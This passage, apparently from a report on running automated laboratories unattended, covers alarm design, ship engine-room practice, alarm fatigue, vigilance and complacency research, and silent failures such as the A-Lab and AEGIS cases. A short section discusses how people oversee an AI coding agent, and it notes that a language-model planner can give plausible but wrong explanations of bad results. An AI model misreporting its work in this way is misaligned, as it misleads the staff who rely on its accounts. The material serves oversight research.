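RoBridge recognises a repeated fault by comparing the type of error and the device or parameter it came from. It ignores the text of the error message, because messages contain volumes and times that differ each time. Two pump timeouts at different times of night therefore count as the same fault. RoBridge keeps the count on disk, so restarting the program does not erase it. The count resets only when a technician takes responsibility for the platform or a run finishes successfully.

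Möller and colleagues write that two independent limits govern restarts, but in describing the rules they explain only the limit on repeated faults. That limit misses a pump and a valve that fail alternately, because no fault occurs twice in a row. It also misses a pump that fails on every second run, because each success resets the count. A cap on total restarts per night would catch both cases, and a laboratory building its own rules should include one.

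The campaign program had a separate rule to halt after five consecutive experiments with a zero yield or no detectable signal, on the assumption that such a streak suggests a broken instrument. The rule is less reliable when the reaction itself often fails. The agent's campaign had two zero yields in 23 experiments, and at that rate five in a row would almost never happen by chance. An earlier campaign on the same reaction, directed by people, had 27 zero yields in 50 experiments. Even if those failures were independent, the chance of five in a row somewhere in the 50 would have been about two in three with a working instrument.

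An unattended laboratory can also need a person without calling one. RoBridge displays requests for a technician in its status reports and in a dialog on the robot computer's screen, but neither will wake anyone. In the overnight run, the software stopped around midnight and the campaign sat idle until morning.

### How ships call an engineer

Complex machinery on merchant ships has long run unattended at night. The rules for this come from SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984) reproduces amendments for "periodically unattended machinery spaces" that took effect in September 1984. The amendments require the ship to be as safe as it would be with engineers in the engine room.

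When a fault on a ship needs attention, an alarm sounds at the engine controls and a light identifies the fault. A selector switch connects the alarm to the engineers' cabins and must always keep at least one cabin connected. The officer on the bridge, who is awake, gets an alarm for anything that needs attention from the bridge. If nobody responds at the controls within a limited time, the system sets off the general engineers' alarm. A UK regulation, *Part VIII Boilers and Machinery* (2004), requires that alarm to be clearly audible in the engineers' accommodation.

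After someone accepts an alarm, its light stays on until the fault is corrected. Accepting one alarm must not block the next. The acceptance shows wherever the alarm appeared, so the bridge can see that an engineer has responded. If its normal power supply fails, the alarm system switches to standby power and raises an alarm about the failure.

Some faults are too urgent for this procedure. When a malfunction presents an immediate danger, SOLAS requires automatic shutdown of the affected machinery as well as an alarm. It also limits how many times in a row an engine may try to start itself, because each attempt uses compressed air that an engineer may need for a manual start. Restart limits in a laboratory can protect scarce reagent in the same way. SOLAS also requires that the crew get a signal if a pump that removes water from the bottom of the ship runs more often than expected, even if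 it is still keeping up with the water. A laboratory chiller that runs more and more often gives a similar early warning.

People also have duties before they leave. The checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* has the crew confirm that no alarms are active or switched off without the chief engineer's permission, that fire detection is working, that the room is empty and that those on the bridge know this. *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, covers ships in port with nobody on the bridge, a gap that laboratories may share. It recommends that the fire alarm then sound wherever a responsible officer is on duty. It also recommends testing the detectors with simulated smoke or flame under different ventilation conditions. Inspections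 continue through the ship's life, and DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces* describes an annual survey.

Ships differ from laboratories mainly in how close help is. A ship's engineer sleeps a few minutes from the engine and a colleague on the bridge is always awake, whereas a chemist on call may live 45 minutes away and the only other person awake may be a security guard. Laboratories can copy the ships' sequence of calls, but their equipment has to stay safe for much longer before anyone arrives.

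### Designing the call

ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation, uses the word "alarm" only for a signal that needs a timely response from a person. By that definition, a message that a run has finished or that software has cleared a fault belongs in a log.

A useful call covers what has happened, what the equipment has done about it, how long the person has and what to do. An example is "Platform 3 has lost cooling. The heater is off and the reactor is safe. The samples will spoil at about 4:30 a.m. Check the pump's circuit breaker, and if the pump won't restart, abandon the plate." Someone woken at 2:15 a.m. can decide from this whether the trip is worthwhile, whereas "Error 417 on device 6" would leave them having to look up the fault on a laptop first.

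Priority should depend on the consequences of doing nothing and the time available to prevent them. ISA-18.2 suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that a high-priority alarm still stands out. A laboratory with unattended runs might divide its alarms like this:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Fire, gas leak or injured person | Building alarm and emergency services, then the person on call |
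| Samples or equipment will be lost within hours | Phone call, repeated until someone accepts it |
| The run has stopped safely but platform time is going to waste | Phone call in waking hours, or at night if the project justifies it |
| Supplies will run out tomorrow | Message for the next visit |

The supervisor should then add up the time each step of the response takes. Suppose the samples spoil two hours after the cooling fails. Detection takes 5 minutes, the first person has 10 minutes to accept the call, the deputy has another 10, travel takes 45 and the repair takes 20. The total is 90 minutes, which leaves half an hour to spare. If the samples lasted only an hour, the repair would come too late, and the laboratory would need a backup pump.

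A deputy is less useful if one event can put both people out of reach, such as a phone network failure or a conference they are both attending. The system should also set a second deadline after someone accepts a call, because a person can answer half asleep and then fall back asleep. If nobody has logged in or reached the building by that deadline, the system should call the deputy.

### How many alarms are too many

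The best-known limits on alarm rates come from process plants. ISA-18.2 lists about 150 alarms a day (roughly one every ten minutes) as acceptable for one operator and about 300 (roughly two every ten minutes) as the most a person can manage. EEMUA 191, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide, rates fewer than one every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation and one every two minutes as probably too demanding. Both guides classify more than ten in ten minutes as difficult to handle. The international standard IEC 62682 closely follows ISA-18.2.

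These figures are for an operator who is awake in a control room. One alarm every ten minutes would make sleep impossible, so someone on call at home needs a much stricter limit.

Alarm rates on ships can far exceed recommended levels. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, analysed alarm logs from 11 ships. One cruise ship averaged about 2,500 engine-room alarms a day. Every ship had more than ten alarms in at least one ten-minute period, and the ships' highest ten-minute counts ranged from 21 to 4,691. The Maritime Executive (2026) reports that fewer than half met a shoreside target of 30 alarms an hour. That target is lenient, because under ISA-18.2 no more than about 1% of hours should have more than 30 alarms.

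On the five ships approved to leave their engine rooms unattended, at least one alarm sounded between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on 30% to 94% of nights, depending on the ship. The paper gives the average as about 63%, but the figures in its table average 67%. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues suggest that the rules for sea trials could be read to mean that 95% of periods of four to six hours should be free of alarms. For eight-hour nights, that is roughly nine in ten without an alarm, which is also a sensible starting target for a laboratory.

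The officers recalled their ten most typical alarms and said that only 29% required action, close to the 26% that control-room operators reported in the 1990s. Among the engineers, 38% said that during large faults they always had to accept alarms without time to read them. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), a follow-up study, found that alarms erode trust and lead crews to use risky workarounds.

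Fixing a few causes can prevent many alarms. On one cruise ship, a researcher and the crew spent seven days on the ten most frequent alarms and dealt with six, which had produced about 21% of all alarms over the previous six months. The owner later fixed the other four, which accounted for another 27%. One pair of alarms came from valves installed the wrong way round, a mistake that removing the alarms or adjusting their settings could have hidden. The most frequent alarm was a heartbeat alarm on the ballast water system, which sounded 56,058 times in six months, or about 300 times a day.

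It is undecided whether ships will get their own limits. Riviera, a maritime news outlet, reported in 2026 that a professional institute of marine engineers had asked the IMO for a separate engine-room standard based on IEC 62682. The institute fears that rules written for the bridge would not suit engineers.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Let *p* be the share of checks in which there is a fault, *d* the share of faults that the detector catches, and *f* the share of fault-free checks in which it raises an alarm anyway. The share of alarms that are real is:

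*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1% of checks involve a fault, and the detector catches 95% of faults but raises a false alarm on 2% of fault-free checks. In 10,000 checks, it catches 95 of the 100 faults and raises 198 false alarms among the other 9,900 checks, so only 95 of 293 alarms, or 32%, are real.

*Towards a Modular Architecture for Science Factories* (2023) cites error rates in materials science experiments from one in 500 samples to one in 50. The same detector, checking each sample once, gives widely different results across that range.

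| Faults | Real alarms per 10,000 checks | False alarms per 10,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 500 | 19 | 200 | 9% |

More reliable equipment thus makes each alarm less likely to be real, unless the detector improves as well. At one fault in 100, catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 32% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 83%. Requiring a second, independent check to agree would raise it to about 96%, though the two together would catch only 90% of faults. A balance that weighs the plate could provide such a check on a camera, but a second image taken through the same dirty lens would not be independent.

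The number of false calls depends on how often a detector checks as well as on its false-alarm rate. A detector that checks once a minute for ten hours makes 600 checks a night, and at a false-alarm rate of 2% per check it would wake someone about 12 times. To keep false calls to one a month, the rate would have to be below about 0.006%.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real, depending on the group. About nine in ten participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were real. If laboratory staff did the same with the detector above, they would ignore about two-thirds of its alarms, including many of the real ones.

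In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. People performed better with more reliable aids, but when reliability fell below about 70%, they did worse than with no aid. Reliability also mattered more when people were busy. Designers have often quoted 70% as a minimum reliability.

The threshold is a poor standard for a laboratory alarm because reliability in this sense counts all of an aid's correct judgements, including the times it correctly stays silent. The detector in the example is right in 98% of its checks, well above the threshold, even though two-thirds of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would score 99%. A single reliability figure also does not distinguish false alarms from misses. In another 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that an aid prone to false alarms harmed performance more than one prone to misses. Participants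 responded less readily when the false-alarm-prone aid raised an alarm and trusted it less when it was silent.

Results from real workplaces are less discouraging. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close together. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored alerts more often or responded to them more slowly. The controllers were already watching the aircraft on their screens, so they could quickly judge whether an alert was real.

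Someone woken at home cannot see the equipment and may have to make a 90-minute round trip to check a false alarm. If the call includes a camera image and the last hour of sensor readings, they can often check it from home. No published experiment appears to have tested this with laboratory staff, but any laboratory can record which calls were for real faults and how quickly people answered them.

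## Why people stop checking equipment that rarely fails

People tend to stop checking equipment that almost never fails, and a silent failure can then go unnoticed for days. They also learn to ignore warnings after many false alarms.

Psychologists distinguish several ways in which people fail to monitor equipment. The vigilance decrement affects someone who watches a camera feed continuously for two hours and misses more as time goes on, even while trying hard. Complacency means checking reliable equipment too rarely, and it mostly affects people who have other work to do. Automation bias means relying on software's judgement instead of looking at the evidence. For example, a technician might replace a pump because the software diagnosed a pump fault, without looking at a pressure reading that contradicts the diagnosis.

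### Watching for two hours

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on military crews, the airmen missed more signals as a flight went on, even though they were trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

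In what became known as the clock test, Mackworth had British military personnel watch a pointer that moved round a dial one step a second. They had to report each time it jumped two steps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* describes about 12 double jumps every half-hour, or roughly one in 150 movements. Participants detected about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 74% in the second and about 72% by the end of two hours.

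Later experiments found the same pattern in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

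Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets from their willingness to report a target when unsure. The measure of ability, called sensitivity or *d*′, is:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Suppose someone at first detects 85% of targets and raises false alarms on 5% of non-targets, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.7. Later the hit rate falls to 75%. If the false-alarm rate is still 5%, *d*′ has dropped to 2.3 and the person has become worse at telling targets from non-targets. If the false-alarm rate has fallen to about 2%, *d*′ is unchanged and the person has only become more reluctant to report.

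Early experiments supported both explanations. In 1963, Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell during a watch, while Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious. A third possibility is that people look away or daydream for a while. They then report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms, which is hard to tell apart from a mixture of the other two effects.

Few laboratories will have anyone watch a platform for hours, but a supervisor may want someone to do so for the first run of a risky recipe. Two people taking alternate half-hours would fit the evidence better than one person watching throughout. They should also know that a mistaken report does little harm, in case reluctance to report is part of the problem.

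### Reliable automation and competing work

Studying complacency requires a different kind of experiment, in which people have other tasks besides monitoring. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave 24 non-pilots a simplified flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants then had to notice and correct themselves.

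Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants, the automation caught the same number each time, always 14 or always 9. For others, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The average number it missed was the same in both conditions, but participants caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed when its reliability varied and only about 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

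In a second experiment, participants monitored only the gauges and caught nearly all the misses, whether or not reliability varied. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and participants in the first experiment had probably been attending to the other tasks.

The automation in these experiments failed between 12 and 42 times an hour, whereas a good laboratory platform may go days without a fault. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested conditions closer to the laboratory's, with one failure in a 30-minute session. More participants caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten, both when they had other tasks as well and when they did only a simple monitoring task. The timing made no difference when the more complex engine task was the only one.

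Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated task for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it. An experienced chemist who also has grant reports to write can therefore become complacent. However, the experiments lasted hours at most, so they don't measure how far checking declines over months of good results.

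### Whether a missed fault proves complacency

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed fault does not show that anyone was complacent. A person monitoring several things has to divide their attention, and even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some events. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

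A laboratory can make a rough version of this calculation. Let a check cost *c*, let silent failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and let each one waste *L* per hour until somebody finds it. With checks every *T* hours, and so an average delay of *T*/2, the total cost per hour is:

*c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

The cost is lowest when the interval between checks is *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*)). If a check costs $20 in staff time (*c*), a failure ruins $40 of data an hour (*L*), and failures occur once in 1,000 hours (λ = 0.001 per hour), the best interval is about 32 hours.

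| Hours between checks | Cost of checks per 1,000 hours | Expected cost of ruined data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2,500 | $160 | $2,660 |
| 32 | $625 | $640 | $1,265 |
| 64 | $313 | $1,280 | $1,593 |
| 168 | $119 | $3,360 | $3,479 |

Someone who checks every 32 hours will let a typical failure run for 16 hours, and is still doing the right thing. If the equipment became ten times more reliable, the best interval would lengthen to 100 hours, and checking less would be sensible. (None of this applies to dangers to people, which the equipment has to contain without relying on a check.)

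Reduced checking becomes complacency when the interval between checks is longer than the real failure rate warrants. That rate can change without anyone noticing. Suppose a worn gripper takes the platform from one silent failure in 10,000 hours back to one in 1,000. Continuing to check every 100 hours now costs the laboratory about $2,200 per 1,000 hours, when more frequent checks could reduce that to $1,265. The person supervising may have no reason to suspect a change, because even at the new rate there is a 37% chance that no failure will occur in the next six weeks. Checking less often also means finding failures later, so people can remain confident in the equipment after it has become less reliable.

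Later experiments have partly answered Moray's objection by measuring checks directly. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many of them each participant looked at. Participants generally looked at too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. This is better evidence than a count of missed faults. Moray could still reply that looking at every relevant reading is not the best policy when each look takes time from other work.

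Dekker and Hollnagel argued more broadly in 2004 that "complacency" is a label investigators attach to a failure afterwards, and that it explains nothing unless they can say what was going on in the person's mind. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that experiments had tied the concept to measurable behaviour under specified conditions. That defence works for the experiments, but not for an incident report that gives complacency as the cause with no record of how often anyone checked. If the technician came every two days, as the laboratory had asked, the schedule is at fault.

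### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Software that suggests what to do can mislead even people who are paying attention. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Both groups had gauges that were always correct. Students without the aid responded to about 97% of the events they were supposed to notice, while students with it responded to only about 59% of the events it did not flag. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

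Manzey's group found that some participants who followed an automated system's wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it, but still did not act on the contradiction. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of people withdrawing attention from information that the automation seems to have dealt with already.

Automation bias is a greater concern with a language-model planner, because the planner can both report a bad result and explain it. If it attributes a falling yield to an inefficient enzyme, the technician may order more enzyme without checking whether the dispenser is delivering it.

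### What happens as automation takes over more

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They ranked automation higher if it did more of a given job or took on later stages of the work. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

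| Outcome as automation increased | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine results and make breakdowns harder to handle. This trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where the automation ranged from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90).

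The second figure, often used to argue for keeping people involved in decisions, is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis. Correlations between rankings also show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so even −0.90 could describe a small loss of performance. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies.

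Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. An experiment they reported in 2020, with licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, did not show the trade-off.

A self-driving laboratory is automated well beyond the threshold that Onnasch and colleagues identified, so their findings give reason to expect problems when people step in. Unlike a pilot in flight, however, laboratory staff can usually leave the platform stopped while they work out what happened, an advantage that most participants in these studies did not have.

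### Drivers, AI agents and laboratories

Recent research on supervision has mostly concerned cars. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies with conflicting results on drivers who supervise partial automation. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and some found a change in mental workload where others found none. Drivers are a poor model for someone supervising a laboratory from home, because they sit in front of the controls and may have only seconds to act.

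Some early evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving every step, they seem to have paid closer attention to the steps that looked wrong, which may be a better use of their time. The analysis does not establish how many mistakes either group missed, so it is unclear whether the experienced users were complacent.

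No published study appears to have measured complacency in automated laboratories, but the conditions that produce it are present because staff have other work and the equipment usually works correctly. Checking may also require a trip to the laboratory rather than a glance, which gives people more reason to put it off. Staff who come in to restock reagents are already there, however, so an extra check takes them only a few minutes.

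A laboratory could study the question with its own records. It would need to know when people actually checked the equipment, not just when they swiped in at the door, and when each silent failure began and when someone found it. If checks become rarer but failures do not, the laboratory has evidence of complacency that would satisfy Moray.

### Giving the task back for a while

One remedy is to return an automated task to people for a short time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using the same kind of flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring poorly did. For the remaining participants, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

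All participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then took manual control for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures afterwards than before. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last until the next day.

This remedy suits someone who is watching a platform continuously. It does little for a person who is asleep or in another building, because nobody is there to take over the task. Staff could prepare and measure one sample by hand at each visit, but that would mainly check the robot. We can only guess whether it would also make them more attentive over the following two days.

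### Letting people meet failures in training

Bahner and colleagues also tested a remedy in their process-plant experiment. During training, some participants experienced wrong diagnoses from the software, while the rest were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later checked significantly more readings, though still not everything. A warning in a manual is therefore less effective than seeing the software fail.

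In a follow-up by the same group, people who had seen the software miss a fault became more careful about missed faults but no more careful about wrong diagnoses, which suggests that the benefit is narrow. Training should therefore cover different ways a platform can fail, such as a dispenser that reports success after delivering too little, a camera that misreads a droplet and a planner that gives a plausible but wrong explanation.

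Older vigilance research suggests the same thing. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who trained with frequent targets did better later, even when targets had become rare. Some of that gain may come from a greater willingness to report, which would also produce more false alarms. Those false alarms are worth accepting in a laboratory where a second look takes five minutes.

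Of the four remedies, this is the easiest to use with people who are away for most of a run, because it takes place beforehand. The experiments tested people soon after training, though, so a laboratory has to guess how often to repeat it. (Deliberately putting faults into a live run is a separate matter, since it also tests whether staff can respond.)

### Requiring an active check

A ticked box labelled "equipment normal" does not show that anyone looked at the equipment. An active check requires a person to enter something they can find out only by looking, such as the weight of a plate or the level in a waste bottle. The software can then compare the entry with the expected value, which it should keep hidden until the person has answered.

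The closest evidence comes from people using AI advice on screen. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people on a task in which an AI system sometimes recommended the wrong answer. Participants who had to choose before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it followed wrong recommendations less often than those who were simply shown it with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which matters in a laboratory because staff look for ways round procedures they dislike.

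Adding a second person does not reliably prevent missed failures. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid did not flag, and as likely to follow its wrong advice. In the same experiment, training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed but not the number of events they missed. Making one named person responsible for a specific check is better than having two people share a general duty to monitor the equipment.

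Active checks fit well into periodic visits. A laboratory can also enforce them by having the software hold the next batch until someone enters a reading. This limits how much bad data can accumulate if nobody comes, but it leaves the platform idle, so it makes much more sense when a visit is due anyway than in the middle of the night. Checks should be few, because a visitor who has to enter forty readings will start copying the previous day's.

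### Showing uncertainty

If people check automation less because it presents every result with the same confidence, showing them when its confidence is lower may help. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 pilots in a simulator, using an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and recommended how to respond. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong advice and stalled the aircraft less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

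In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI prediction but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. The scores can improve accuracy only if the person knows something the software does not. A technician at the bench often does, because they can see a bent needle or a cloudy solution, but a technician reading the score on a phone has little information to add.

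In self-driving laboratories, the uncertainty that a planner calculates is usually about the chemistry, not the equipment. If a half-blocked pipette delivers 20% too little every time, the results will agree with one another, the statistical model will fit them well, and its uncertainty σ(*x*) will fall as the bad data build up. A supervisor who saw that number would be reassured just when a check was most needed.

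A more useful display would focus on the measurements. It could show when someone last verified each instrument, how far the latest control sample was from its expected value, and which results rest on a single reading. An absent supervisor will not watch the display, but the same information can go in the message that calls them or in their checklist for the next visit, with the least certain item first.

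## Finding failures that raise no alarm

A silent failure leaves an ordinary-looking number in the record. If a dispenser misses a well, the instrument still measures that well, and the software records a low yield for a recipe that was never made. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that can invalidate a sound experimental plan. Each kind of failure leaves a different trace.

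| Failure | What the record shows | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or short dispense | A low yield for a recipe that may be good | The weight of the vial or plate |
| Drifting sensor | Results that creep in one direction | A known sample in every batch |
| Swapped samples | Two correct readings attached to the wrong recipes | Barcode scans, or a repeat in another position |
| Wrong analysis | A wrong number calculated from a sound signal | A person looking at the raw data |

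### One bad measurement, followed through four rounds

Suppose a planner can choose among seven recipes with increasing amounts of one ingredient. Their true yields, in order, are 40%, 45%, 52%, 60%, 72%, 80% and 74%, so recipe 6 is best. The laboratory first tests recipes 2 and 6, but the dispenser fails to add an ingredient to recipe 6, and the software records a yield of 20% instead of 80%.

The planner uses the upper confidence bound with κ = 1, so it picks the recipe with the highest sum of predicted yield and uncertainty. Before any tests, its model predicts a yield of 50% for every recipe, with an uncertainty of 20 points. The model assumes similar recipes give similar yields (a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours, 0.49 between recipes two apart, and so on) and treats every reading as exact.

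| Round | If the first reading is correct | If the first reading is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Recipe 2: 45%; recipe 6: 80% | Recipe 2: 45%; recipe 6: 20% |
| 1 | Recipe 7: 74% | Recipe 1: 40% |
| 2 | Recipe 5: 72% | Recipe 3: 52% |
| 3 | Nothing untried scores above 80%, so the search ends there | Recipe 4: 60% |
| 4 | | Nothing untried scores above 60%, so the search ends there |

Every measurement after the first mistake was correct, yet the search ended 20 points short. It never tried recipe 5, which would have given 72%. By round 4 the model predicted about 41% for that recipe, with an uncertainty of 12 points, and their sum of about 53% was below the 60% already achieved. Allowing for measurement error in the model would have reduced the effect of the mistake, but the search would still have started in the wrong place.

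A falsely high reading usually does less lasting damage than a falsely low one, because the planner keeps testing similar recipes and their results contradict it. After a falsely low reading, the planner avoids the experiments that would correct it.

Something similar happened in the contact-angle campaign in which software recorded failures as 180°. Möller and colleagues report that the first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not make from its stock solutions. The next eight suggested mixtures all contained less than 20% ethanol, but the best angle of the session eventually came from a mixture with about 50%, the most the platform could make.

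### AEGIS: checking a pipetting robot

Some liquid-handling robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 measure the pressure in each pipette to detect faulty transfers. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot common in university laboratories, has no pressure sensors. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for the missing sensors with a rule checker and a webcam.

Before a run, a language model checks the robot's program against 22 written rules. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. A program that reuses the tip will run without an error message but can contaminate the control.

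The researchers tested this check on 24 programs. They had planted an error in 13 of them and believed the other 11 were correct. All five language models they tried found all 13 planted errors. The models also found a real tip-reuse error in two of the supposedly correct programs, which came from Opentrons tutorials. They wrongly flagged one to three of the remaining nine programs with the rules, and three to eight without them.

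Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the perfect score applies only to mistakes that someone has already written a rule against. Catching those mistakes is still useful for a laboratory that repeats the same few procedures.

During the run, the webcam photographs the pipette at four moments: drawing up liquid, moving, dispensing and just after dispensing. The software turns the pictures into a list of 9,216 brightness values, *x*. It then finds the closest match, *x̂*, it can build from 15 patterns learned from normal pipetting. The squared difference, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², measures how unusual the transfer looks.

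Setty and colleagues tested this detector on recorded transfers with planted faults, using the robot's 1,000-microlitre pipette.

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| 25% of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| 50% dispensed | 2 of 3 |
| 75% dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |
| All faults | 23 of 36 |

The detector flagged 64% of the faulty wells in the test, but it also flagged 6 of the 10 normal ones, so an alarm at this setting is almost worthless. The paper reports that 79% of flagged wells were faulty, but 78% of all the wells in the test were faulty, so flagging wells at random would have given nearly the same result. If only 2% of wells were faulty, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

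The false-alarm rate was measured on only ten normal wells, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A different threshold might work better. Regardless of the threshold, the detector would rank a faulty well as more unusual than a normal one about 80% of the time.

In live use, the detector sends unusual wells to a vision-language model, which decides whether to pause the run. The researchers also tried sending the model every well after the first six. They planted one fault in each run and did five runs for each combination.

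| Fault | Unusual wells sent to the model | Every well sent |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | Not run separately |

The vision-language model wrongly paused the robot once, on a normal well of water, so the second stage seems to remove most of the false alarms. Sending every well to the model would cost about $10 a plate, compared with $1.63 for the unusual wells alone. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed dispense. If it uses one tip for several wells, it may have contaminated the next well by then.

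The results for water matter most, because many laboratory solutions are just as clear. The detector also did worse with a 20-microlitre pipette, catching only 31% of faults. Because the system uses the first six wells of each run as its standard for normal pipetting, it could miss a pipette that was half-blocked from the start. AEGIS looks useful for detecting missing tips and checking coloured liquids, but a laboratory would need to weigh its samples to catch short dispenses of clear liquids.

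### What happened at the A-Lab

The analysis can also produce a wrong claim even when the robots do everything correctly. In November 2023, the A-Lab team in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days and described them as new materials. The lab's robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software then used the pattern to determine whether each product matched its target.

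Critics including Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, published a preprint the following January. They found "systematic errors all the way through", in both the computation and the experiments, according to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* In the version published in *PRX Energy* in 2024, they went through the products one by one and concluded that none was a new material.

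The critics mainly blamed unreliable automated fits to the diffraction patterns and predictions that assumed each element occupied its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, elements often share positions, so many of the compounds reported as new were probably disordered versions of known ones. Scientific American recounts that the *Nature* paper later needed a correction.

Repeating the experiments would not have exposed these errors, because the same software would have drawn the same conclusion from the same pattern. A crystallographer could have caught many of them by inspecting the fits and searching for known materials made of the same elements, without checking all 41 products. If half of the products had a recognisable problem, a random sample of five would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. The critics had the advantage of knowing what to look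 for, but they worked from information that the laboratory had before it published.

### When the planner makes the mistake

A planner can misread good data or propose a badly designed experiment. Equipment monitoring will not detect either error, because the robots carry out the instructions correctly.

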